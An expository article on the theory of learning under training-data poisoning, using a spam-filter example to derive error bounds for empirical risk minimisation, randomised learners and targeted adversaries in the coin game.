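# Robust learning under training-data poisoning: stability guarantees for choosing a hypothesis from a finite class

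## The learning problem, the corruption budget and what stability means

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. Anyone who can post reviews, send email or edit public web pages can place a few examples in someone else's training set, and the system's owner often cannot tell them from the rest. Robust learning is the study of how much damage a limited number of such examples can do, and which learning procedures keep the damage small. In the simplest version of the problem, a learner must choose one prediction rule from a finite list. The damage then depends mainly on the fraction of the data the attacker controls and the length of the list.

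Leslie Valiant in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1993, studied learning from examples that an adversary had partly corrupted. In 2002, Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz analysed "nasty noise", in which the adversary reads the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. None of these adversaries knew which test case the learner would later have to answer. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave formal definitions for an adversary who knows the test case, and much of the recent theory concerns this stronger adversary.

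### Choosing a rule from clean data

Suppose a company wants to filter spam using ten yes-or-no tests, such as whether a message has more than three links or whether the sender is unknown. Each test can be on or off, and a filter marks a message as spam if at least one of the tests that are on returns yes. There are therefore 2^10 = 1,024 possible filters.

Each message is a pair (x, y), where x is the content and y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The company has a sample S of n = 10,000 labelled messages. The theory assumes that these are independent draws from one unknown distribution D, which will also generate future mail. Each candidate rule h is called a hypothesis, and the full list of m = 1,024 rules is the hypothesis class H. The training error L_S(h) is the fraction of the sample that h labels wrongly. The population error L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a new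 message from D. The company cares about L(h) but can compute only L_S(h), so it is natural to choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

ERM can go wrong even when nobody has touched the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the danger to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If the line-up contains enough poor archers, one of them will probably have a lucky day. For a single rule fixed in advance, luck of this kind is rare. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average strays from its mean by a or more:

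P( |L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ a ) ≤ 2 exp(−2na²).

With m rules in play, the chance that at least one of them strays is at most the sum of the m separate chances, which is 2m exp(−2na²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small number δ and solving for a shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ a, where a = √( log(2m/δ) / (2n) ).

The guarantee for ERM takes one more line. Write ĥ for the rule that ERM picks and h* for the rule with the lowest population error. Then

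L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + a ≤ L_S(h*) + a ≤ L(h*) + 2a,

where the middle step holds because no rule has a lower training error than ĥ. ERM therefore loses at most 2a = √(2 log(2m/δ)/n) against the best rule on the list, the form of the bound in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). For the spam filter with δ = 0.05, a is 2.3 percentage points and the loss is at most 4.6 points.

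The logarithm of m appears because the chance of bad luck for each rule falls exponentially as a grows, so a slightly larger a is enough to cover many more rules. Squaring the length of the list, from 1,024 rules to just over a million, raises the bound only from 4.6 points to 5.9. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the log m term to having to learn which of m predictors is best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as the information needed to describe one member of the class. For example, ten binary digits are enough to name one filter out of 1,024.

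The size of H becomes a serious problem once log m is as large as n. In Seldin's example, the task is to predict whether each of 2n students was born on an even or an odd day. H contains every possible assignment of answers to students, so m = 2^(2n). After a sample of n students, some hypothesis fits perfectly, but the learner has seen at most half of the students and can only guess about the others, so its population error is at least 1/4.

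Most quantities in the theory of poisoning are averages over the random sample, so an average version of the bound is useful too. Let G be the largest value of L(h) − L_S(h) over H, and write E for an average over samples. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality and the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality, from which Alquier's tutorial starts, give

exp(t E[G]) ≤ E[exp(tG)] ≤ m exp(t²/(8n)).

Taking logarithms and choosing t = √(8n log m) gives E[G] ≤ √(log m / (2n)). The loss of ERM is at most G plus the term L_S(h*) − L(h*), which averages to zero, so the same bound holds for the average loss. Here the bound is 1.9 points. Either way, the clean benchmark is of order √(log m / n) and vanishes as the sample grows.

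All of this is for the agnostic case, where we assume nothing about how good the best rule is. In the realisable case, some rule in H makes no errors, and learning is much faster. A rule with population error above a makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − a)^n ≤ exp(−an). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample perfectly has population error at most (log m + log(1/δ))/n. For the spam filter, this bound is 0.1 of a percentage point.

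### The corruption budget and the two games

The corruption budget η is the largest fraction of the n training examples that an adversary may replace. If η is 1 per cent, the adversary can read all 10,000 messages and replace any 100 of them with new ones, with any content and any labels. A sample S' is allowed if it differs from the original sample S in at most ηn positions. If ηn is below 1, the adversary cannot change any examples and the clean theory applies unchanged. Gao and colleagues also define adversaries who can only flip labels, only add examples or only remove them. Replacement includes label-flipping, and it is essentially as powerful as adding and removing together, except that it keeps the sample the same size.

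What the adversary knows matters as much as the budget. A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's data, to take a case from Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, wants one application approved and has no interest in the bank's overall error rate. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set out the targeted game in these steps:

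1. The adversary picks the distribution D.
2. A sample S of n examples and one test case (x, y) come independently from D.
3. The adversary looks at S and at (x, y), and replaces up to ηn examples to make S'.
4. The learner trains on S' and outputs a rule, A(S'). It knows neither the test case nor which examples are false.
5. The rule predicts A(S')(x), and the learner fails if this differs from y.

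The learner's error under attack is then

attacked error = average over S and (x, y) of [ max over allowed S' of P( A(S')(x) ≠ y ) ].

The probability inside the brackets is over the learner's random numbers, if it uses any. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary can choose a separate poisoned sample for each test case.

In the untargeted game the adversary must commit to S' before the test case appears, so it must use the same poisoned sample for all future messages. The maximum over poisoned samples therefore moves outside the average over test cases. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so any guarantee against a targeted adversary also holds against an untargeted one. The converse is false, and the gap can be large. Suppose the adversary's budget is enough to push a learner to any one of 100 rules, and each rule errs on its own separate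 1 per cent of messages. The untargeted adversary can cause an error rate of at most 1 per cent. The targeted adversary can find the rule that errs on the given message and push the learner to it, causing an error every time.

A learner may also be randomized. Under private randomness, the adversary prepares S' without knowing the learner's random numbers, while under public randomness it sees them first and can fit the attack to them. In the formula, public randomness puts the maximum inside the average over random numbers as well, so the attacked error of any given learner is at least as high as under private randomness.

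Excess error is the attacked error minus the population error of the best hypothesis in H on clean data. If the best of the 1,024 filters errs on 3 per cent of mail and the learner errs on 11 per cent under attack, the excess error is 8 percentage points. The best hypothesis has no separate error under attack because, as Gao and colleagues point out, vulnerability to poisoning is a property of learners, and a fixed rule ignores the training data. The learner may be proper, meaning that it always returns a member of H, or improper, meaning that it may return something else, such as a majority vote of several filters.

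### Attacked error as clean error plus instability

Chance errors from a finite sample and changes of prediction under tampering both contribute to the attacked error. Hanneke and colleagues separate them with a quantity that ignores the true labels altogether. The prediction stability of a learner A is

λ = average over S and x of [ max over allowed S' of P( A(S')(x) ≠ A(S)(x) ) ].

Despite the name, small values are the good ones: λ = 0.05 means that the adversary can change the prediction on 5 per cent of test cases, on average. Write "clean error" for the learner's average population error when nobody tampers. The basic fact, whose proof Hanneke and colleagues leave to the reader, is

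max(clean error, λ) ≤ attacked error ≤ clean error + λ.

The proof is short for a deterministic learner. Fix a sample S and a test case (x, y), and define three events. C is the event that the learner, trained on the clean sample S, is wrong on x, meaning A(S)(x) ≠ y. U is the event that some allowed S' changes the prediction, and V is the event that some allowed S' makes the prediction wrong.

C implies V, since the adversary may leave the sample unchanged. U also implies V, because if two allowed samples lead to different predictions, at least one of those predictions is wrong. Conversely, suppose V happens because of some S'. If A(S)(x) was already wrong, C holds. If it was right, S' has changed it, and U holds. So V is exactly the event "C or U", and its probability is at least the larger of the probabilities of C and U and at most their sum. For example, a filter with a clean error of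 3 per cent and λ = 5 per cent has an attacked error between 5 and 8 per cent. The attacked error is 5 per cent if the adversary can flip the filter's prediction on every message it already gets wrong.

The upper half of the bound also holds for randomised learners. With the same random numbers, A(S') errs only if A(S) errs or the two predictions differ, so its error probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those two events. The lower half needs more care than Chornomaz and colleagues give it when they call the whole bound trivial. For example, a learner could toss a private fair coin and predict the outcome if its sample contains an even number of spam messages, and the opposite outcome if the number is odd. This learner errs half the time whatever the adversary does, so its attacked error is 1/2. Yet one replacement can reverse every prediction, so λ = 1. In general, λ is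 only guaranteed to be at most twice the attacked error, because two predictions can differ only if at least one of them is wrong.

A technique that Chornomaz and colleagues use elsewhere in their proof repairs the bound. The learner draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, uses the same r for S and S', and predicts 1 whenever r is at most the probability that the original learner would have predicted 1. Error rates stay the same, but the predictions from S and S' now differ with probability exactly |p − p'|, where p and p' are the two probabilities of predicting 1. This difference cannot exceed the larger of the two error probabilities. The gap does not affect their guarantees, which depend only on the upper half.

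Subtracting the error of the best hypothesis from both sides of the upper half shows that excess error under attack is at most clean excess error plus λ. The design goal is to make both terms small with one procedure. Making λ small is easy on its own. A learner that always returns the filter with all ten tests off has λ = 0, but if 40 per cent of mail is spam, it misclassifies 40 per cent of mail with or without an attack. ERM is close to the opposite extreme. Its clean error is excellent, but when several rules nearly tie, a few examples can change which one it chooses.

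### Stability before adversaries

Prediction stability has an older relative with a different purpose. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, measured how much a learner's loss changes when one example drops out of the sample, or when a fresh random draw from D takes its place. They wanted to bound the gap between training error and population error without counting hypotheses, and their setting has no attacker in it. Their hypothesis stability averages the change over samples and test cases. Their uniform stability, β, bounds the change for every sample, every dropped example and every test case. For losses between 0 and 1 they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, population error exceeds training error by at most

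2β + (4nβ + 1) √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

which is informative when β shrinks like 1/n.

A learner can have very good average stability of this kind and still be easy to poison. A five-nearest-neighbour filter labels a message by majority vote among the five most similar messages in its sample of 10,000. By symmetry, a given training message is among those five with probability 5/10,000, so dropping it changes the prediction at most 0.05 per cent of the time. A targeted adversary can replace three training messages with copies of the test message, all carrying the label opposite to the current prediction. These copies outvote the other two neighbours, unless the sample already held copies of that message. Corrupting 0.03 per cent of the sample is therefore enough to change almost any single prediction. Hanneke and colleagues attribute the difference to the adversary choosing which examples to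 replace after seeing the test case, and being able to replace many of them. The adversary also writes the new examples, whereas in Bousquet and Elisseeff's setting they are drawn from D.

Uniform stability transfers better to poisoning because its bound already holds for the worst sample. One replacement changes the loss by at most 2β, so ηn replacements change it by at most 2ηnβ. If β = c/n for some constant c, this bound is 2cη, which is a meaningful guarantee against poisoning. However, uniform stability is not useful for deterministic classifiers. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a learner whose loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong has uniform stability of either 0 or 1, and 0 means that it always returns the same rule. Randomised learners can have values in between because their probability of error can change by a small amount.

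### Distances, privacy and dimension

Analysing a randomised learner means comparing distributions over rules. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, a coin that lands heads half the time and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance 0.1. If training on S and on S' gives distributions over filters at distance v, the probability that any given message gets the verdict "spam" differs by at most v. If both verdicts are decided using the shared number r from the previous argument, they differ with probability at most v.

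Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 to protect individuals in a database, limits how much changing one example can alter the distribution of a randomised procedure's output. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. A standard illustration is a survey in which each person reports the true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Changing a person's true answer changes the probability of each report by a factor of at most 3, so ε = log 3, about 1.1.

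Changing k examples one after another multiplies probabilities by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. An adversary with budget η can change k = ηn examples, so the resulting total variation distance is at most 1 − e^(−εηn). For 100 corrupted messages and ε = 0.001 this bound is 0.095, so under the shared-number device λ is at most 9.5 per cent. For ε = 0.1 probabilities can change by a factor of about 22,000, and the guarantee is useless. Privacy protects against poisoning only when ε is small compared with 1/(ηn), but a learner with ε very close to zero hardly responds to its data. Exponential weights, which draws rules at random and favours those with low training error, has a single parameter that controls this trade-off.

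The number m can exaggerate how varied a class is, since many of its rules may behave almost alike. The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Labelling d points in every way takes 2^d different rules, so a finite class has d ≤ log2 m. The spam filters reach this limit. If ten messages each trip exactly one of the ten tests, and each trips a different one, the switches can produce all 1,024 labellings, so d = 10. If the company instead had 1,024 filters that computed the same spam score and differed only in the cutoff, they could label one message either way. But with two messages of different scores, no cutoff would mark the lower-scoring one as spam and let the higher-scoring one through, so d = 1 although m is unchanged. Infinite classes can also have a small dimension. Straight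 lines through the origin of a plane, each with a choice of which side to call spam, can label two suitable points in all four ways. They can label any three points in at most six of the eight ways, as Seldin notes, so d = 2 although log m is infinite.

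## Corruption by an adversary who does not know the test case

Unmodified ERM is robust to an untargeted adversary. Its extra loss is at most twice the corrupted fraction, regardless of the number of hypotheses in the class.

### Why ERM loses at most 2η

Replacing one of the n examples changes a rule's training error by at most 1/n, so replacing ηn of them changes it by at most η. This is true of every rule in H at once, whatever the adversary writes. Let ĥ be the rule that ERM picks from the poisoned sample S', and suppose, as in the clean case, that every rule's error on the original sample S is within a of its population error. Then

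L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + a ≤ L_S'(ĥ) + η + a ≤ L_S'(h*) + η + a ≤ L_S(h*) + 2η + a ≤ L(h*) + 2η + 2a.

The middle step holds for the same reason as in the clean case. Each of the other steps moves either between the two samples, which adds η to the bound, or between the clean sample and the population, which adds a. For the spam filter with 100 of 10,000 messages corrupted, 2η is 2 percentage points and 2a is 4.6, so ERM's error rate is at most 6.6 points above the best filter's. On average over samples, the bound is 2η + √(log m / (2n)), or 3.9 points.

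The number of rules m appears only in the sampling term. A longer list makes it more likely that a bad rule will fit the sample well by chance, but it does not increase the poisoning term, because a false message cannot change any rule's training error by more than 1/n. More data reduces only the sampling term. With a million messages, that term, 2a, falls to 0.46 points, but the poisoning term stays at 2 points if the adversary still controls 1 per cent of the messages.

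The factor of two arises because one replacement can lower a bad rule's training error and raise a good rule's at the same time. If the adversary replaces a message that only the good rule gets right with one that only the bad rule gets right, the gap between their training errors changes by 2/n.

### Two targets that produce the same data

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, proved that no learner that outputs a deterministic rule can guarantee an error below 2η on any non-trivial class. They also proved that a learner can achieve any error above 2η on classes of finite VC dimension, with a number of examples polynomial in the usual parameters and in the inverse of the gap between that error and 2η.

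Two rules and one very common message are enough to prove the lower bound. Suppose η is 10 per cent and a single newsletter, always with the same text, makes up 20 per cent of all mail. Two filters in H agree on everything else, but one marks the newsletter as spam and the other marks it as legitimate. One of them is perfectly accurate, and the learner has to find out which. A clean sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 2,000 copies of the newsletter, all with the same label. The adversary changes the label on half of them, so the learner receives about 1,000 copies labelled spam and 1,000 labelled legitimate, whichever filter is accurate. A larger sample would not help, because the adversary could split the labels in the same way. A deterministic filter must give every copy the same label, and if that label is wrong, it errs on 20 per cent of mail, which is 2η.

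A filter that tosses a fresh coin for each copy of the newsletter errs on only 10 per cent of mail, whichever label is true. A learner that instead tosses one coin at the end of training to choose which of the two filters to install also has an average error of 10 per cent, but half the time its users end up with a filter that errs on 20 per cent. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) works out how much such randomised hypotheses can reduce error in general, which depends on exactly what the adversary may do.

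### Malicious, nasty and label-only noise

Under malicious noise, each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary writes it. The adversary can insert anything but cannot choose which genuine examples disappear. Valiant introduced this model in 1985 and suspected that learning would be "only feasible with very low error rates". *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) confirmed this with a general form of the newsletter argument, called the method of induced distributions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) restates their result that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 5 per cent, the noise rate has to stay below about 4.8 per cent.

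Solving for the error gives η/(1 − η), which is one ninth when η is 10 per cent. In that case, about 9,000 of the 10,000 messages are genuine. If the disputed newsletter makes up one ninth of real mail, about 1,000 of the genuine messages are copies of it, and the adversary can match them with 1,000 copies bearing the opposite label. A deterministic filter may then choose the wrong label and err on one ninth of real mail, or 11.1 per cent. ERM does no worse when H contains a perfect rule. That rule disagrees with at most 1,000 examples, so ERM's choice does too. Even if all of those disagreements are on genuine messages, ERM's choice errs on one ninth of them, and therefore on about one ninth of real mail, because the genuine messages are a fair sample of it.

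Nasty noise is the untargeted game with budget η, except that the number of replacements is random with average ηn. The 9,000 surviving messages are no longer a fair sample, because the adversary chose which 1,000 to replace. The hypothesis ERM chooses may err on 1,000 of the survivors and on all 1,000 of the original messages that were replaced, which is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 2η again. Diochnos reserves "poisoning" for adversaries with a budget who choose their targets, and by that definition nasty noise is much closer to poisoning than malicious noise is.

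Under label-only noise, which Bshouty and colleagues called nasty classification noise, the adversary still chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. The attack on the newsletter changed only labels, so 2η remains the best that a deterministic hypothesis can achieve. The optimum is the same for agnostic noise, where the adversary must decide how to corrupt the labels before the sample is drawn.

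Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) showed in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, even with coin-tossing hypotheses. They could reach that bound only with a sample larger than the number of possible messages. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), which is 9.5 per cent at η = 10 per cent, and they left open whether a reasonable sample could do better. Blanc's learner reaches the lower bound with a reasonable sample. The table gives the optimal errors for the three models, assuming that some rule in H is perfect and omitting sampling terms that vanish as n grows.

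| Noise model | Best deterministic hypothesis | Best randomised hypothesis | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 11.1% falls to 5.6% |
| Nasty | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% falls to 15% |
| Nasty, learner knows how messages are distributed | 2η | η | 20% falls to 10% |
| Label-only | 2η | η | 20% falls to 10% |

### How Blanc's learner halves the error

The learner does not know which examples are false, so Blanc asks for a hypothesis that would be good whichever rule turned out to be the true one. For every rule c in H, the hypothesis must satisfy

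(its expected number of mistakes on the examples that c fits) ≤ ½ × (the number of examples that c does not fit).

Suppose a hypothesis meets this condition for all c. The true rule fits all 9,000 genuine messages and fails to fit at most 1,000 false ones. The hypothesis therefore makes, on average, at most 500 mistakes on the genuine messages, or 5.6 per cent.

Blanc writes the condition as a loss. Labels are +1 and −1, and h̄(x), a number between −1 and 1, is the average prediction for message x. The loss against c is the average over the sample of

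c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

If c fits the example, this expression is four times the probability that the hypothesis gets the example wrong; otherwise it is −2. Requiring a loss of at most zero is therefore the same condition as before. Because the loss in this form is linear in h̄, Blanc can use John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

Imagine a game in which the learner picks a hypothesis and an opponent answers with the rule c that gives it the greatest loss. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do as well in this game as in an easier one, where the opponent goes first and announces a probability distribution μ over H. It is therefore enough to find a good reply to each μ. For a given message, let u be the probability that a rule drawn from μ marks it as spam, and let s be the probability that the learner's hypothesis does. If the message carries the label "spam", the condition becomes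 u(1 − s) ≤ (1 − u)/2. If it carries the label "legitimate", the condition becomes (1 − u)s ≤ u/2. The learner cannot trust the label, so s has to satisfy both:

1 − (1 − u)/(2u) ≤ s ≤ u/(2(1 − u)).

Such an s always exists because, with r = u/(1 − u), the lower limit is at most the upper one whenever r + 1/r ≥ 2, which holds for every positive r. When μ splits evenly, both limits equal 1/2 and the hypothesis must toss a fair coin, as it did for the newsletter. When 60 per cent of μ favours "spam", s must lie between 0.67 and 0.75. When at least two thirds of μ favours "spam", the hypothesis may answer "spam" every time.

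The hypothesis therefore has to favour the majority more strongly than μ does. In Blanc's construction, the hypothesis handles each message by drawing seven rules from μ and taking their majority vote with probability 16/19, and otherwise drawing one rule and following it. When u = 0.6, this gives s = 0.69. Majorities of seven rules have a VC dimension only a constant factor above d, so about d/ε² examples bring the error within ε of the optimum. The size of the class again affects only the amount of data needed.

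The learner can start with any rule as μ, use ERM on a reweighted sample to find the rule with the greatest loss, shift some of μ onto that rule and repeat. This takes on the order of 1/ε rounds and avoids a search through all hypotheses.

### Nasty and label-only noise under the same method

The same learner has an error of at most 3η/2 against nasty noise. It makes at most 500 mistakes on the 9,000 messages that remain and, in the worst case, misclassifies all 1,000 that the adversary removed, for a total error of 15 per cent. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, in general, an error of τ under malicious noise can be converted to about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise.

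Blanc proves that counting every missing message against the learner is unavoidable when the class is rich enough. Take a class that can label 1,000 types of message in every possible way. Type A and type B each make up 10 per cent of mail, and the other 998 types share the rest, with about eight copies each in the sample. The adversary removes nearly all copies of B, leaves about eight with the wrong label, and fills the empty places with wrongly labelled copies of A. The learner sees an even split of labels for type A and can only guess, so on average it mislabels half of that type, or 5 per cent of all mail. Type B now looks like any other rare type. Most labels on rare types are correct, so distrusting them all would cause more errors than it prevented. But if the learner trusts them, it mislabels type B, which is another 10 per cent of mail. The exact lower bound is 3η/2 minus a term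 of order 1/d, so it approaches 3η/2 only as the VC dimension d grows.

A learner that knew how common each type was would notice that B had almost vanished. Blanc uses such evidence to bring the error down to η. For each rule c, the learner works out what fraction of the sample the adversary must have replaced if c were true, counting both labels that contradict c and types of message that appear too often. It then finds a hypothesis that disagrees with each c on no more than the fraction of messages computed for c. The learner can use a clean, unlabelled sample of messages instead of full knowledge of the distribution. It needs about d/ε² labelled examples, but Blanc leaves open whether it can run efficiently given only a subroutine for ERM.

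The solution is shorter when only the labels are corrupted. The learner looks for a hypothesis that disagrees with each rule c on no more of the sample than the labels do. Against any announced distribution μ over the rules, it can follow the majority of μ. On a message where μ puts weight u on one label and 1 − u on the other, the majority disagrees with a rule drawn from μ with probability min(u, 1 − u). The rules that contradict the given label have weight u or 1 − u, which is at least as large. Since the labels contradict the true rule on at most a fraction η of the sample, the hypothesis also disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction η. The messages are unchanged, so they remain a fair sample of mail.

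No single learner is optimal in all three models. Suppose two thirds of the copies of a disputed message are labeled "spam". The optimal learner for malicious noise must predict "spam" at least three quarters of the time, in case the adversary wrote the other third. The optimal learner for label-only noise must predict "spam" at most two thirds of the time, in case the adversary flipped those two thirds. Someone who wants the best guarantee must therefore decide in advance which attack to expect, although the learner for malicious noise still beats ERM's guarantee in all three models.

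### Why mixtures of members of H fall short

ERM is proper, and among deterministic hypotheses it is optimal for all three kinds of noise. Blanc shows that randomised learners cannot reach the optimal errors by drawing a member of H for each message.

Suppose there are ten equally common types of message, and H contains ten rules, each of which marks exactly one type as spam. The adversary can relabel 10 per cent of the sample, which is enough to relabel every copy of the one true spam type as legitimate. The learner then sees no messages labelled spam and cannot tell which rule is true. If it draws a wrong rule from H, it errs on two types, the one the rule marks and the one it misses. Whatever probabilities the learner uses, it draws at least one of the ten rules with probability at most 1/10. If that rule is the true one, the error is at least 9/10 of 20 per cent, or 18 per cent. In general,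 when the adversary can relabel a fraction η of the sample, this bound is 2η(1 − η).

A filter that lets everything through would err on only 10 per cent. It is not in H, but the majority vote of any three different members of H produces it, since no type gets more than one vote to block it. In a similar construction for malicious noise, mixtures have an error of at least η, or 10 per cent here, although 5.6 per cent is possible.

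The case for fresh coin tosses is weaker than the case for voting. Blanc points out that the 2η lower bound depends on a "heavy" message, one that appears many times in the data. When no message is heavy, the learner can toss the coins once to fix a verdict for each possible message, and the resulting deterministic filter has nearly the same error. When heavy messages occur, Blanc sees little practical reason not to memorise their labels, though this does not help if the adversary has split those labels evenly.

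### Near ties between hypotheses

All of these guarantees concern the error over the whole stream of mail. They allow ERM to switch to a hypothesis that gives particular messages the opposite labels, as long as the new hypothesis is about as accurate as the old one.

Suppose filter A blocks mail from unknown senders, and filter B blocks mail with more than three links. Both catch nearly all spam. A also blocks invoices from new suppliers, which make up 10 per cent of mail, and B also blocks newsletters, which make up another 10 per cent. Both misclassify the same further 2 per cent, so each has a population error of 12 per cent. Every other filter misclassifies more than 20 per cent.

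The sample of 10,000 happens to contain 990 of these invoices, 1,010 newsletters and 200 of the messages that both filters get wrong. A therefore makes 1,190 mistakes and B makes 1,210, so ERM chooses A. The adversary now replaces 11 newsletters with 11 invoices, all correctly labelled as legitimate. A makes 1,201 mistakes and B makes 1,199, so ERM chooses B. Changing 0.11 per cent of the sample, without one false label, has reversed the classification of 20 per cent of all mail, while the overall error is still 12 per cent.

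An untargeted adversary gains nothing from this switch. A targeted adversary pushes ERM to B to get a particular newsletter blocked, or to A to get a particular invoice blocked. In a clean sample, the number of invoices minus the number of newsletters has a standard deviation of about 45. An adversary with a budget of 100 messages can shift this difference by 200, so it can almost always make ERM choose the filter it wants. ERM's attacked error in the targeted game is then about 22 per cent, which is an excess error of 10 points. In the untargeted game, the 2η term allows an excess of only 2 points.

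A larger sample makes this worse, because the chance difference between A and B grows only like √n, while a budget of 1 per cent grows like n. Even if the filters are not tied, the adversary can overturn any lead smaller than 2η in a large sample, provided the two filters disagree on enough messages.

Rubinstein and Simma (2010), in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied the effect of ties without an adversary. They replaced one example with a fresh random draw and analysed the probability that ERM's loss on the new example changes. When two or more rules in a finite class tie for the lowest population error, this probability is of order 1/√n. When one rule is strictly best, it shrinks exponentially with n. If the only rules are "always spam" and "always legitimate" and exactly half of mail is spam, the probability is about 1/√(2πn), or 0.4 per cent for 10,000 messages.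 Having a strictly best rule therefore protects well against one random replacement, but against an adversary who controls a fixed share η of the data, that rule's lead must exceed 2η.

A learner could remove the problem by tossing a coin between A and B for each message. It would block half of the invoices and half of the newsletters, and its error would stay at 12 per cent even if the adversary knew the test message in advance. A better tie-breaking rule would not remove the problem, because every deterministic learner can face a version of it.

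## Two hypotheses and one test point: why the learner must randomise

A near tie needs only two filters and one message on which they disagree. Suppose all the company's mail is copies of a single newsletter. Some recipients regard it as spam and others do not, so each copy has label 1 with probability p and label 0 otherwise. One filter in H blocks the newsletter and the other lets it through. Since the messages are identical, the training sample is just a sequence of n zeros and ones, and the learner's task amounts to guessing the next toss of a coin with unknown bias p.

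Hanneke and colleagues call the poisoned version the coin game. The adversary first chooses p. It then sees all n + 1 tosses, including the last, which the learner must predict, and changes up to ηn of the first n.

A learner that knew p would always predict the more likely side and would err with probability min(p, 1 − p). The better of the two filters has the same error, so a learner's excess error is its probability of error minus min(p, 1 − p). Any class with at least two hypotheses contains this game, because two different hypotheses must disagree on some x, and the adversary may pick a distribution D that produces only that x. So whatever an adversary can do to someone guessing coin tosses, it can do to a learner for any such class.

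### Majority vote on a fair coin

ERM predicts whichever side came up more often. Let the coin be fair, with n = 10,000 and a budget of 1 per cent. The number of ones in a clean sample averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the last toss is a 1, the adversary can turn 100 ones into zeros to make 0 the majority. The attack fails only if the clean sample had more than 5,100 ones, which is two standard deviations above the average and happens about 2 per cent of the time. The majority vote therefore errs about 98 per cent of the time, whereas always predicting 1 would err only 50 per cent of the time.

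An untargeted adversary could not raise the error here, because any prediction made without knowledge of a fair coin toss is wrong exactly half the time. All 48 points of excess error come from the adversary knowing the test case.

### Every deterministic learner has a breaking point

Changing the threshold or using a more complicated rule does not help, because Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is a coin on which an adversary with a small budget can make the learner fail almost every time.

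A deterministic learner assigns an answer, 0 or 1, to each of the 2^n possible sequences. Let α(p) be the probability that it answers 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. If it answers 1 to the sequence of all zeros, the adversary picks p = 0, and the learner is wrong every time without any tampering. If it answers 0 to the sequence of all ones, the adversary picks p = 1, and the learner is again always wrong. The remaining learners have α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1.

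A particular sequence with j ones has probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). Since α(p) is a sum of such terms, it is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous. It goes from 0 to 1, so it equals 1/2 at some bias q, and the adversary picks that q. At this bias, the sequences that the learner answers with 1 have total probability 1/2, and so do those that it answers with 0. Whichever answer the adversary wants, it has to move the sample into a set of probability 1/2.

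Such a set is never far away. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, studied how much of a space of independent outcomes lies close to a given set. For a set A of probability 1/2, the inequality that the attack needs is

P( more than b changes are needed to move the sample into A ) ≤ 2 exp(−b²/n).

We can see why the right scale is √n from the number of changes needed to reach A. Changing one toss changes this number by at most one, so, like the number of ones in the sample, it rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. The sample is already in A half the time, which makes the number zero, so its average cannot be much larger than √n.

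With n = 10,000 and b = 200, the bound is 3.7 per cent. An adversary with a budget of 2 per cent can therefore force any deterministic learner to err at least 96 per cent of the time, on a coin chosen for that learner. With 315 changes, the adversary's chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000. The fraction of the sample that the adversary must change shrinks as the sample grows, and is of order 1/√n apart from a logarithmic factor. For a million tosses, 2,000 changes, or 0.2 per cent, are enough to force the same 96 per cent error rate.

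The better of the two filters errs at most half the time on any coin, so an attacked error close to 1 is at least about twice the best error. The ratio is about two for a learner that switches its answer at a fair coin. A learner that answers 1 only if at least 90 per cent of the sample are ones switches at q close to 0.9. The better filter errs about 10 per cent of the time on that coin, so the attacked error is about ten times the best error.

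An adversary allowed more changes can also make the coin more predictable and still fool the learner. Suppose q is 1/2 and the adversary picks p = 0.4 instead. It can disguise this coin as a fair one by turning each zero into a one with probability 1/6, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. This takes about 1,000 changes out of 10,000. The disguised sample has exactly the distribution of fair tosses, so the adversary can push the learner to the wrong answer as before. Allowing for random variation, 1,530 changes in total are enough. The better filter errs 40 per cent of the time on this coin, while the learner errs more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

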